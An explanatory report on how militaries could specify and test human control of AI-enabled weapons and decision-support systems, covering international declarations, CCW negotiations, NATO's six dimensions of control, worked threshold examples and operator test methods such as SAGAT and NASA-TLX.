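# Measuring human control of military AI and assuring trusted autonomous systems

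## What militaries have promised and why it has to be measured

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data, manage supplies, propose targets and guide weapons. Since 2023, dozens of governments have promised in a series of international texts that people will remain responsible for these systems and that human judgement will remain part of the use of force. Whether such a promise holds for a particular system used by a particular crew is a factual question. Answering it requires defining control, having operators use the equipment and recording what they manage to do. This work draws on weapons testing, the psychology of human operators and safety engineering, and it is well behind the promises.

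### Systems, weapons and the loop

An AI-enabled system is military equipment or software in which an AI component produces predictions, recommendations, decisions or actions. The category extends well beyond weapons, and *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) includes payroll and promotion software in military AI. Questions of control are most pressing for two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or assessments for a person to accept or reject. In principle, the two differ greatly because decision-support software harms nobody until someone acts on its output, but the difference shrinks if that person accepts every proposal.

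This definition of an autonomous weapon follows American policy; governments have not agreed on an international one. The British Ministry of Defence set a stricter definition in 2017, reserving "autonomous" for systems that can understand high-level intent and choose a course of action (Krause, 2021, *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*). A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself would meet the American definition but probably not the British one. Krause prefers to treat autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on how operators and machine share command, which decisions the machine takes over, and how mature and reliable the machine is.

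Militaries usually describe a person's role by its place in a loop, the repeated cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and attacking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, a human is "in the loop" when the weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. This includes a homing missile that steers itself to a target a person chose. A human is "on the loop" when the weapon picks targets while an operator watches and can halt the attack. A human is "out of the loop" when the weapon needs no further intervention after activation.

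US policy prohibits none of these arrangements. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this does not require a human in the loop, so a commander can assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. These definitions come from the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive, the latest version listed in the Service's March 2026 briefing. They may change, because a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish-language version of a Bloomberg story.

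The four-aircraft example is an invented case in which one operator supervises four uncrewed aircraft, one of them armed. The software marks a vehicle as a target and proposes a strike. If the operator doesn't stop the strike within 40 seconds, the armed aircraft attacks.

She is on the loop. Suppose the designers change one rule, so that the strike needs her approval instead of going ahead unless she vetoes it. She is now in the loop. The change matters if she is distracted, because the strike won't happen if she doesn't respond. But she still has the same 40 seconds, the same screen and three other aircraft to watch, and she is no better at telling a sound proposal from a mistaken one. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, objects to the labels for this reason and wants the Pentagon to stop evaluating AI by them. He thinks the issue is how, and to what extent, people retain control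 over a process, wherever they sit in it.

The record of air defence supports him. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, examined systems that keep a person in or on the loop and found that, after long stretches with little to do, operators often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to authorise force, based on the output of a machine they only partly understand. Bode counts such difficulties among the factors in the downing of three civilian airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and in two friendly fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

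The way a weapon is described can also change while its hardware stays the same. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, autonomously. The manufacturer replied that an operator fully performs the drone's missions. Bode found that the company had earlier advertised the drone as having both autonomous and manual modes.

Testers therefore need a definition of human control that describes an ability to make informed choices in time to bring about a system's desired effects or prevent undesired ones. Control is nominal when a person is formally part of the process but lacks the time, understanding or power to change the outcome. The description of the four-aircraft operator's job does not show whether her control is real or nominal.

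### What states have signed

Most of the promises are in four international texts, none of which is a treaty. Two date from February 2023, when the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. There the United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Endorsing states undertake to train users against automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking it over. They also undertake to give each system explicit, well-defined uses, test it rigorously within those uses throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. None of the Declaration's ten measures contains the words "human control". The nearest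 phrase is in the introduction, which places military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control".

Under one clause, states should make their development methods and data sources auditable by their own defence personnel. Steene, who helped to develop the text, and Jenks explain that the clause does not require states to give access to anyone outside their defence establishments. An ally or citizen who wants to know whether a government has kept its word therefore depends on what that government chooses to release.

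In the summit's Call to Action, the participants of REAIM (2023) promised to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions, and stressed human oversight "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". The quoted phrase is unusual for such a text because it concedes that a person can be present and still be unable to oversee anything. Counts of the Call's supporters differ. The Dutch minister, Hoekstra (2023), spoke of more than 60 countries in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*. A month later, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) gave 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

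In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states supported a Blueprint for Action, according to the South Korean foreign ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) is firmer on principle than on testing. Under the Blueprint, responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", and states are to maintain appropriate human involvement, including measures on judgement and control over the use of force. It also lists combat decision-support systems among the applications that deserve particular attention. Its supporters committed to further discussion of testing.

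The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced the most practical text but drew the least support. REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026) says that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the right degree of human involvement depends on factors such as training and fatigue. It also says that states should give operators a structured familiarisation phase, keep audit trails, and limit each system to the defined uses they have tested it for. On the day, 35 of the 85 countries present signed, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*. An undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names, so others evidently joined later, but it does not include the United States or China.

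An adviser on the process told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, while several delegates blamed tension between Washington and its European allies. The reporting does not separate the two causes, so it does not establish that governments sign principles but resist specifics.

American practice may be changing. Bloomberg reported, in a story NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text describes a future shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, since the doctrine concerns the future and the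 official was describing the present, but an outsider can't tell from either how much a monitoring human could change.

None of the four texts sets a number, a test procedure or a pass mark for human control. Bode concludes that states broadly agree on the need for human control, but that the quality it must have remains unclear. Some of this vagueness is deliberate. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, defends "appropriate" as a flexible word because the right level of judgement differs between weapons, theatres and even functions of the same weapon. That is a sound argument against a single standard for everything from a ship's missile defence to a planned air strike. Each state can still set a standard for each system, and if it doesn't, nobody can show that it has broken its promise.

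### Three meanings of "human-centred"

The Blueprint also calls for AI applications that are "ethical and human-centric", but doesn't define "human-centric". People who use that term, or "human-centred", may mean any of three things.

One meaning is accountability, so that a person or a state answers when something goes wrong and nobody can blame the software. The evidence for this is in orders, logs and chains of command. Another is design around the user, so that operators understand the system, can work it under pressure and have had suitable training. The evidence for this comes from watching operators use the system. The widest meaning covers whether everyone the system affects, including civilians near the target, fares better or worse. The evidence for this has to be data on harm or a credible estimate of it.

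One of these can easily be present without the others. In the four-aircraft example, a log may list the operator as responsible for a strike that she had no real chance of stopping, which is accountability with only nominal control. Her screen may be clear even though the software has misidentified the people in the vehicle. The US government has argued that automated target identification and engagement can make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. If so, the automation would be human-centred in the widest sense, but those results would not be evidence that an operator was in control.

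A poll at the Seoul summit shows that the meaning of "human-centred test and evaluation" is unsettled even among people who work with the term. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) reports how the audience at one session responded to statements about what such testing is. About a fifth of the audience worked mainly in testing, and the others came from law, diplomacy, defence policy, human rights and related fields. More than half agreed, with little dissent, that it means testing systems with human operators in the intended context before use. They agreed equally that it means evaluating how effective the systems are with those operators, and that it means deployed systems comply with international humanitarian law. But more participants disagreed than agreed that it means measuring human performance when people use AI-enabled systems.

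It is hard to hold both views, because measuring how effective a system is with its operators means recording what the operators notice, how long they take and which errors they catch. Those are measurements of human performance. Some participants may have read the statement as a description of current practice, in which case their disagreement was a fair complaint, while others may have thought it proposed grading soldiers. Helmer and colleagues report only bands of agreement, with no reasons or head count, so the poll is weak evidence of what the participants thought and can't be generalized beyond them.

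Participants also had little enthusiasm for the broadest meaning. More of them rejected than accepted the statements about prioritising the reduction of unintended harms and about improving justice outcomes, and they split evenly on designing for operators' wellbeing. Definitions were among the topics they did not want to spend time on.

### From principle to measure

Test and evaluation (T&E) means collecting evidence about how a system behaves and judging it against stated criteria. Verification means checking whether the system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it serves its purpose in use. These four activities are together called TEVV. If the specification for the four aircraft requires a stop command to reach the armed one within a second, engineers can verify that by timing it. The system may pass that test and still fail validation, because operators busy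 with the other three aircraft tend to take 38 seconds to notice the proposal. Assurance is the wider work of establishing justified confidence that a system meets stated claims in its intended use. It includes the test results, the argument that they are sufficient, and someone's decision to accept that argument.

A principle gives an aim, such as appropriate human involvement. A measure adds a quantity, a way of obtaining it and the conditions under which it holds. A pass mark turns the measure into a requirement that a system can fail. For the invented system, one measure might be the share of mistaken strike proposals that trained operators stop within 40 seconds while supervising all four aircraft late in a shift. But an operator who stops every strike would get a perfect score, so testers would also need to count the sound proposals that she blocked.

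Operators need to take part in tests, even though testing the software alone is much cheaper, because a system's performance also depends on how well they correct its errors. Helmer and colleagues point out that a system whose algorithm is 95 per cent reliable may do worse in practice than one at 90 per cent, if people struggle to correct the first algorithm's errors. In an invented example of 1,000 proposals, the better algorithm makes 50 mistakes, and if these are hard to spot and operators catch only 5, then 45 get through. The weaker algorithm makes 100, but if these are easy to recognise and operators catch 80, only 20 get through. A buyer who compared only the algorithms would choose the wrong system. The example leaves out the correct proposals that operators sometimes overrule, and Helmer notes that evaluators often leave them out too. He adds that many military systems rely on a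 human to fix the machine's errors, but that the people who build and test them generally do not check whether the human can.

Human control is hard to measure partly because testers have too few operators. They can run software through an enormous set of scenarios, and with AI they usually need to. But for most systems they can recruit tens of operators at best, and each gets through only a few cases. Simulated operators would close the gap, but Helmer judges that nobody can yet model them in a validated way. A claim that people control a system will therefore tend to rest on far fewer trials than a claim that its algorithm works.

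## Human control as something that can be specified and tested

Because so few operators are available, testers need to know exactly what they are looking for. Diplomats have argued over the wording of human control for more than a decade, and governments still use several terms that require different things. A NATO research group split control into six parts, each of which an engineer can turn into a requirement. The group did not set thresholds for these requirements, which are harder to choose than the parts themselves.

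### The competing terms

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory call "meaningful human control" the most widely used term. Their paper does not represent British policy. They credit the campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews, with popularising the term. "Meaningful" sets a standard of quality, so a person who merely presses a button doesn't meet it. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

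The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", requires less at the moment of attack, because a commander can satisfy it by deciding to send the weapon. NATO's AI principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" along with clear human responsibility, according to a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

Britain opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". Involvement is broader than control because it includes the people who design, test and deploy a weapon as well as those who operate it. It is also easier to claim, since almost anyone who worked on a system was involved in it. Australia has not chosen a wording in its published doctrine. According to an article in The Cove, written from experience of coalition operations,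 Australian commanders in these operations work to whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool.

Boardman and McNeish use "nominal human control" for a failure of control in which people are included mainly to satisfy a policy or to act as a "moral crumple zone". Elish coined that phrase for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's actions, as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

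People can judge the same strike differently depending on which term they apply. Suppose the four-aircraft operator's commander studied the area carefully before sending the aircraft but had no real chance of stopping a mistaken strike. An American official could argue that the commander had exercised appropriate judgement. A British official could also point to the work of the designers and testers. Someone applying meaningful human control would ask whether any of these people could have prevented the mistake.

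Boardman and McNeish collected five adjectives and nine nouns that negotiators combine to describe the human role, and they do not claim the list is complete. Human Rights Watch, in *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), treated two of the combinations as interchangeable and argued that "the characterization is more important than the specific term". That is surely right for testing, provided someone describes what the human role involves.

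### What negotiators have agreed

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised repeatedly. The provisions on human control became weaker over those revisions.

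In July 2024 the draft counted weapons as autonomous if they needed "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed the phrase because it closed a loophole. The November 2024 draft included a ban on using autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Neither the phrase nor the ban appears in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. Under that version, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to keep the weapons' use lawful, and states "should" ensure it through a list of measures. Human Rights Watch complained in January 2026 that the draft no longer made clear that a weapon lacking such control was prohibited.

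Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair had also moved the provision from the part of the draft that restates existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This made human control look like a new obligation for states, and some of them later took care to deny that it was one.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, the report lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, the properties that would have been easiest to test.

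A smaller edit matters nearly as much, because it could make the requirement easier to meet. The chair explained when introducing a late draft that one can't ensure that people understand a weapon, so the text would instead ensure that it "can be understood", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Testers have to question operators or watch them use a weapon to show that they understand it, but a government might claim that a weapon can be understood because it has a good manual.

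Even the position of the word "human" was in dispute. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains a request to attach it to both "judgment" and "control". The request appears to have failed, since the chair and the Turkish delegate say "control and human judgment" in the transcripts. That wording leaves room for control by technical means.

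The chair said, in a statement that the United Nations transcribed, that the text now defines an autonomous weapon by what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, which may have made the text stronger. On his reading, a drone with both a manual and an autonomous mode would count. So would the armed aircraft in the four-aircraft example, if operator approval is only a setting that someone can switch off.

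Governments that accepted the report disagree on what they accepted. Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of use. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Russia called human control important but wanted states to decide its forms and methods, and Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

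The review conference ended on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Austria, Brazil and five other countries had proposed negotiations on binding rules, but the proposal failed, according to the Associated Press story in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate was to "develop" a text, according to the conference president, whose account Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* took from Swiss radio and television. The Associated Press gives the verb as "elaborate". By September, 70 of the 128 parties had backed negotiations, according to a Stop Killer Robots count reported by Human Rights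 Watch, but the conference required consensus, so a majority was not enough.

None of these accounts of the conference mentions an agreed definition of human control, let alone a way of testing for it.

Support for negotiating is also easily mistaken for support for a particular term. According to The Cove, 42 states advocated "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), written a few days after the meeting, quotes the same statement as declaring readiness to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, which used the wording "context-appropriate".

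### Six parts of control

The NATO work began with an exploratory team on meaningful human control, which proposed six dimensions of it. A research task group, HFM-330, then spent four years building on them. The group's working definition of human control is an ability to make informed choices in sufficient time to influence a system, and it covers future effects as well as immediate ones. An older description by Boardman and Butcher included enabling "the best possible operational outcomes", which can't be tested because nobody knows what the best possible outcome would have been.

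The first dimension is freedom of choice, meaning how many of the possible courses of action are open to the user. The four-aircraft operator has little freedom if she can only stop a strike or let it happen, since she may want another look at the vehicle first. The second is the ability to affect the system's behaviour, which depends on what her equipment allows. The third is enough time to take in the information, decide, and act.

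The other three concern knowledge. She needs an accurate enough understanding of the situation, such as who is near the vehicle. She needs to understand the system's state, including where its information came from, how good that information is and why the software proposes a strike. And she needs to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances, including how the environment will affect it.

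Each of these dimensions is a matter of degree, but a tester can't average them. An operator with unlimited time and perfect information but no working stop command has no control over the strike, even with high scores on five dimensions. A project therefore needs a minimum for every dimension. The time needed also depends on the other dimensions, because an operator who finds the display confusing takes longer to reach the same understanding.

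The NATO group drafted at least one example system requirement for each dimension to make the dimensions usable in design, and put criteria in square brackets for each project to replace. A system must provide "[sufficient time]" for an appropriately trained person to understand the situation and the system's state, predict its behaviour, decide whether to intervene, and do so. It must also provide the information needed for a "[sufficiently accurate]" understanding of the current situation and of the likely future situation in which it will act unsupervised. Two of the requirements have no bracketed criterion: trained people must be able to constrain the system's effects, for example through limits on time, area or permitted behaviour, and the people who field and operate the system must have suitable environments to train in.

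Boardman and McNeish define a requirement as a statement that is unambiguous and that someone can test or measure. By that standard, the drafts are templates that become requirements only when a project fills them in. The drafts for freedom of choice and for ability to affect behaviour are almost identical, with "[sufficient freedom of choice]" in one and "[sufficient functionality]" in the other, so a careless project could test one and claim to have met both. "Appropriately trained" isn't in brackets but also needs to be defined, because a system that passes with test pilots may fail with the crews who will use it.

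### Filling in the blanks

Boardman and McNeish leave the analysis to each project and expect acceptance tests for many of the requirements to involve users in live or simulated conditions. With invented thresholds and an invented division of responsibility, a completed set of requirements for the four aircraft might look like this.

| Dimension | Threshold for the four aircraft | Who chooses it, and on what grounds |
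|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The operator can stop a strike, postpone it, or send an unarmed aircraft for another look | The commander and a legal adviser, from the rules of engagement and the precautions the law requires |
| Ability to affect behaviour | A stop command takes effect within 1 second, at any point before weapon release | The buyer, from engineers' measurements of delay in the data link |
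| Time | 75 seconds between the alert and weapon release | Testers measure how long operators take; the official who accepts the risk decides what share of them must manage it |
| Understanding of the situation | In 19 of 20 test cases, operators correctly report whether civilians are within the blast area | The commander and a legal adviser, from the harm a mistake would do |
| Understanding of the system | In 9 of 10 cases, operators notice that a sensor has failed or that its data are out of date | Engineers and testers, from the faults most likely to produce a wrong proposal |
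| Ability to predict behaviour | Before take-off, operators correctly foretell in 9 of 10 scenarios whether the software will propose a strike | Testers and trainers, from the conditions the crews expect to meet |

The time requirement shows how a project might set a threshold. Suppose that operators who are busy with the other aircraft typically take 38 seconds to notice a proposal. They then need 25 seconds to study the vehicle and its surroundings, 15 to check what the software has relied on and 10 to decide, and the stop command takes 1 second to arrive. The total is 89 seconds, but the operator has only 40. An alarm that cut the noticing time to 5 seconds would reduce the total to 56, which is still too long. These are typical times, so many operators will need more. If 19 out of 20 operators finish within 75 seconds with the alarm, 75 seconds is a defensible threshold, and the existing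 design fails because it allows only 40.

The commander may object that most targets drive out of range within a minute. That is a reason to change the task, perhaps by giving each operator fewer aircraft or having her settle some of the questions before take-off. Writing 40 seconds into the requirement would not help, because operators would not think any faster. If no change brings the task within the available time, the operator cannot control this kind of strike from her console.

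Trials can establish that 19 out of 20 operators finish within 75 seconds, but not whether 19 out of 20 is good enough. That depends on how much harm could result when an operator takes longer, and on what the military gains by accepting that risk. Someone with the authority to accept the risk therefore has to choose the figure and sign off on it. If the engineers choose it by default, they are making a decision about civilian lives that they were not asked to make.

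Testing a high threshold also takes more trials than most projects can run. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of attempts succeed, testers need 59 successes in a row, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. The calculation assumes independent attempts. Twenty operators making three attempts each would produce 60 attempts, but these would not be fully independent, since a slow operator will probably be slow all three times.

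The completed table would hold only for the conditions assumed in the project. Boardman and McNeish warn that forces may have to reassess human control rapidly during an operation as the environment or the command structure changes. They add that people can control each system on its own but lose control when several interact. If a neighbouring unit's drones began sending targets to the operator's software, she might meet every threshold in the table for her own aircraft and still not know where a proposal had come from.

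### Control exercised in advance

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair of the Geneva talks asked delegates whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects and engages a target. The NATO definition allows this, because someone who sets limits in the morning that prevent a bad strike in the afternoon has influenced the system in sufficient time.

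Boardman and McNeish write that control set in advance may be the only feasible kind when the enemy or the weather has cut communications, the system has to respond too quickly for a person to intervene, there are too many systems to supervise, or the information is too complex for a person to process. People can then restrict where, when and how a system operates, programme its responses to particular events and set conditions for aborting. To do this, they have to think through the moral and legal contingencies beforehand.

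The December 2025 draft contains a similar list. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during the mission. A working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross for the last expert session (ICRC, 2026) goes further on targets. It recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, which would include tanks but not a civilian lorry that soldiers had borrowed.

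Limits of this kind change the expected number of mistaken attacks by an amount that a project can estimate. Suppose the armed aircraft may attack one type of military vehicle in a certain area without asking. Let *r* be the number of similar-looking civilian vehicles that enter the area each hour, *t* the length of the mission in hours, and *p* the chance that the software mistakes any one of them for a target. If nothing else stops the aircraft, the expected number of mistaken attacks is *r* × *t* × *p*. With two such vehicles an hour and a 5 per cent chance of error, a half-hour mission gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05, or an average of one mistaken attack in 20 missions. A three-hour mission gives 0.3, or six in 20. A commander who will accept an average of no more than one mistaken attack in 100 missions can authorise missions of up to six minutes.

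Halving the area would roughly halve *r* if traffic is evenly spread. A limit of one engagement makes a second mistake impossible even if the estimates are badly wrong.

The estimates of *p* and *r* may well be wrong. Testers can measure *p* only in the conditions they thought to test, and *r* is based on last week's observations of the roads. If people start to flee along one of those roads, the commander's six minutes are no longer safe. Control in advance therefore gives people plenty of time but makes them depend far more on prediction. This control becomes nominal when the limits are so loose that the person who set them could not have foreseen what would happen within them. For example, a commander who authorises attacks on vehicles across a whole province for a month controls very little, even if the authorisation form is complete.

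### Fast defences and lost links

A gun that defends a ship against missiles has to fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot. A missile flying at 900 metres a second arrives 20 seconds after the radar first detects it 18 kilometres away. The ship's designers can't write 75 seconds into the requirement, because the attacker determines how much time there is. If an officer had to approve each shot anyway, the approval would be nominal and would probably leave the ship less protected.

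The officer can still control when the gun is in automatic mode, which directions it covers and what speeds and altitudes count as a threat. So testers should examine these decisions rather than the shot itself. They could show officers recorded radar tracks of missiles, airliners and friendly aircraft, ask which ones the gun would engage under the current settings, and compare the answers with a simulation of the gun. The air-defence disasters that Bode studied show how serious the consequences of poor control can be. An officer might pass easily on the open sea but fail near a busy air route with the same gun and settings, which is a good argument for the term "context-appropriate control". Near the air route, the officer would also need to notice in time that the gun should be switched off.

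A lost data link raises a different problem, because the operator may understand everything and still be unable to act. If jamming cuts off the armed aircraft while a proposal is pending, the aircraft attacks under the original rule, because a strike goes ahead unless she vetoes it. Requiring her approval for the strike would leave the decision with her even after the link is lost, because the aircraft wouldn't attack without it.

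The designers could also have the aircraft return home when it loses contact, or let it continue within limits that a commander has already approved. The December draft allows several designs, because it says states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. Returning home is the safest option for civilians, but it lets an enemy stop the aircraft by breaking contact. This military disadvantage creates pressure to let the aircraft continue.

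If the aircraft carries on without the link, the authorisation should expire after a set time, six minutes on the earlier figures, because the commander's knowledge of the area goes out of date at the same rate whether or not the link works. Testers can cut the link at random moments in a simulated mission, including the last seconds before release, and check whether the aircraft does what its designers intended and whether the operator had correctly predicted what it would do.

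### Two objections

According to Boardman and McNeish, Kwik and a number of states are concerned that meaningful human control is a poor tool for making law or policy because it is ambiguous and lacks a unifying theory. Kwik evidently thinks this can be fixed, since the 2022 article raising the concern is titled *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. The NATO group responds with its draft requirements. Although nobody can say in general how much time is meaningful, a project can require a particular system to give its crew 75 seconds and then test whether it does.

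That answer works for engineering but only partly for law, because the ambiguity is now in the bracketed values. A government that wants to keep its 40-second window can write 40 where another would write 75, and both can claim to have specified human control. If states alone decide the forms of control, as Russia proposes, nothing prevents this. A treaty could fix the numbers itself, but no single number would suit both a ship's gun and a planned air strike. It would be more realistic to require each state to set a threshold for each system, record its reasons and test real operators against the threshold. Lawyers can already work with standards as open as "feasible precautions" because commanders have to give reasons for what they did. Such a requirement wouldn't guarantee good thresholds, but it would let anyone entitled to see the records identify bad ones.

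The other objection is that control at the time of the attack isn't necessary. Gunners can't recall a shell once they have fired it, and nobody thinks that makes artillery unlawful. On this view, an attack should be judged on whether it distinguishes soldiers from civilians, avoids disproportionate harm and follows proper precautions. If an autonomous weapon does this more reliably than a tired crew, insisting on a human veto could lead to more deaths. Russia made a related claim in Geneva, that autonomous weapons have big advantages which can reduce harm under humanitarian law, but the transcript contains no evidence for it.

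This argument works against the demand for a human decision on every shot, but not against the six dimensions, because the NATO group counts limits set in advance as control. The comparison with artillery also holds only in part. Gunners know roughly where and when a shell will land, but the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where, as Anews explains. The Red Cross draws the same contrast with a bullet. Limits on area, time and targets make up for some of that lost knowledge, and the case for doing without a human veto depends on the strength of those limits.

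Even a weapon with a very good record needs limits, because that record comes from particular places, enemies and weather. Somebody has to judge whether the next mission is similar enough for the record to apply. That person needs time, an understanding of the situation and the system, the ability to predict what the system will do, and the power to prevent its use.

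## Measuring what operators know, notice and have time to do

Most methods for measuring what operators know, notice and have time to do come from aviation, where researchers needed to find out whether pilots could cope with new cockpits. Military testers can apply them to AI-enabled systems with little change. Each method covers only part of human control, and an operator can do well on several of them and still have very little control over the system.

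### What the operator knows

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening around her, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The best-known test of it is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the American engineer Mica Endsley developed in the late 1980s.

Testers work out with experienced operators what someone doing the job needs to know, and turn this into questions. They then run the task in a simulator, freeze it at a moment the operator can't predict, and blank her screens. She answers a few of the questions from memory before the simulation resumes. The simulator records the true situation at the freeze, so testers can mark each answer right or wrong, with some tolerance for quantities such as distance.

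The questions cover all three levels of awareness. The operator of the four aircraft might have to say how many people are standing near the vehicle, whether the vehicle is inside the area where she is allowed to attack, and where it will be in 30 seconds.

Testers should score each question separately, because a total can hide a dangerous gap in what operators know. Suppose 12 operators go through three freezes each, and they correctly answer whether civilians are within the blast area 27 times out of 36. That is 75 per cent, well below the 19 in 20 suggested earlier for the four aircraft, and perfect answers about fuel and altitude don't make up for it. The question about civilians is also yes-or-no, so an operator who guessed would be right about half the time.

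A fictional case in the human factors annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) suggests which questions would matter most for an armed drone. The operator is defending a position against armoured personnel carriers. It is her third time in the field using a drone with an autonomous attack mode. The drone's software can't tell friend from foe because both sides use similar vehicles, so she has to be certain the mode is off while she flies over her own troops. Near the target, she switches it on and confirms which vehicle to attack. The video cuts out when the drone is several hundred metres from the vehicle, and she can no longer abort the attack. She learns that the drone has stopped the vehicle only through a teammate who is watching video from another aircraft.

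The annex names no measuring instruments, but testers could build a SAGAT session around this story. They could freeze the simulation during the approach and ask the operator which mode the drone is in and whose troops are below it. They could freeze it again after the video is lost and ask whether she can still call the drone off, because if she wrongly answers yes, she is relying on a control she no longer has.

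Freezing a task also disturbs it. The operator gets a rest she wouldn't have in combat, and once someone has asked her about civilians she will probably look for them more carefully. In Endsley's own experiments, a few short freezes made no measurable difference to pilots' performance, but that is less reassuring for a decision that lasts 40 seconds. Testers can't freeze such a decision and also time it, so they need separate runs. Testers can instead leave the screens on, ask the operator a question while she works and time her answer. A fast answer suggests that she already knew or knew where to look. This avoids the interruption but gives a busy person one more thing to do.

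### How hard the operator is working

Workload affects control because an overloaded operator skips checks and an underloaded one stops paying attention. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988.

Right after a task, the operator rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales. Mental demand, physical demand and temporal demand (time pressure) describe the task, while effort and frustration describe her experience of doing it. On the performance scale she judges how well she did, with 0 for perfect and 100 for failure. She then compares the scales in all 15 possible pairs, picking the one in each that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she picks a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. Testers multiply each rating by its weight, add the results and divide by 15. With invented ratings, the four-aircraft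 operator's score might look like this:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 15 | 1,080 |

Her score is 1,080 ÷ 15 = 72. Many researchers skip the weighting to save time and take the plain average, which here is only 57, mainly because sitting at a console takes no physical effort. Anyone comparing two systems therefore has to use the same method for both. There is no agreed score at which people lose control, so the index is better for comparing designs than for passing or failing one.

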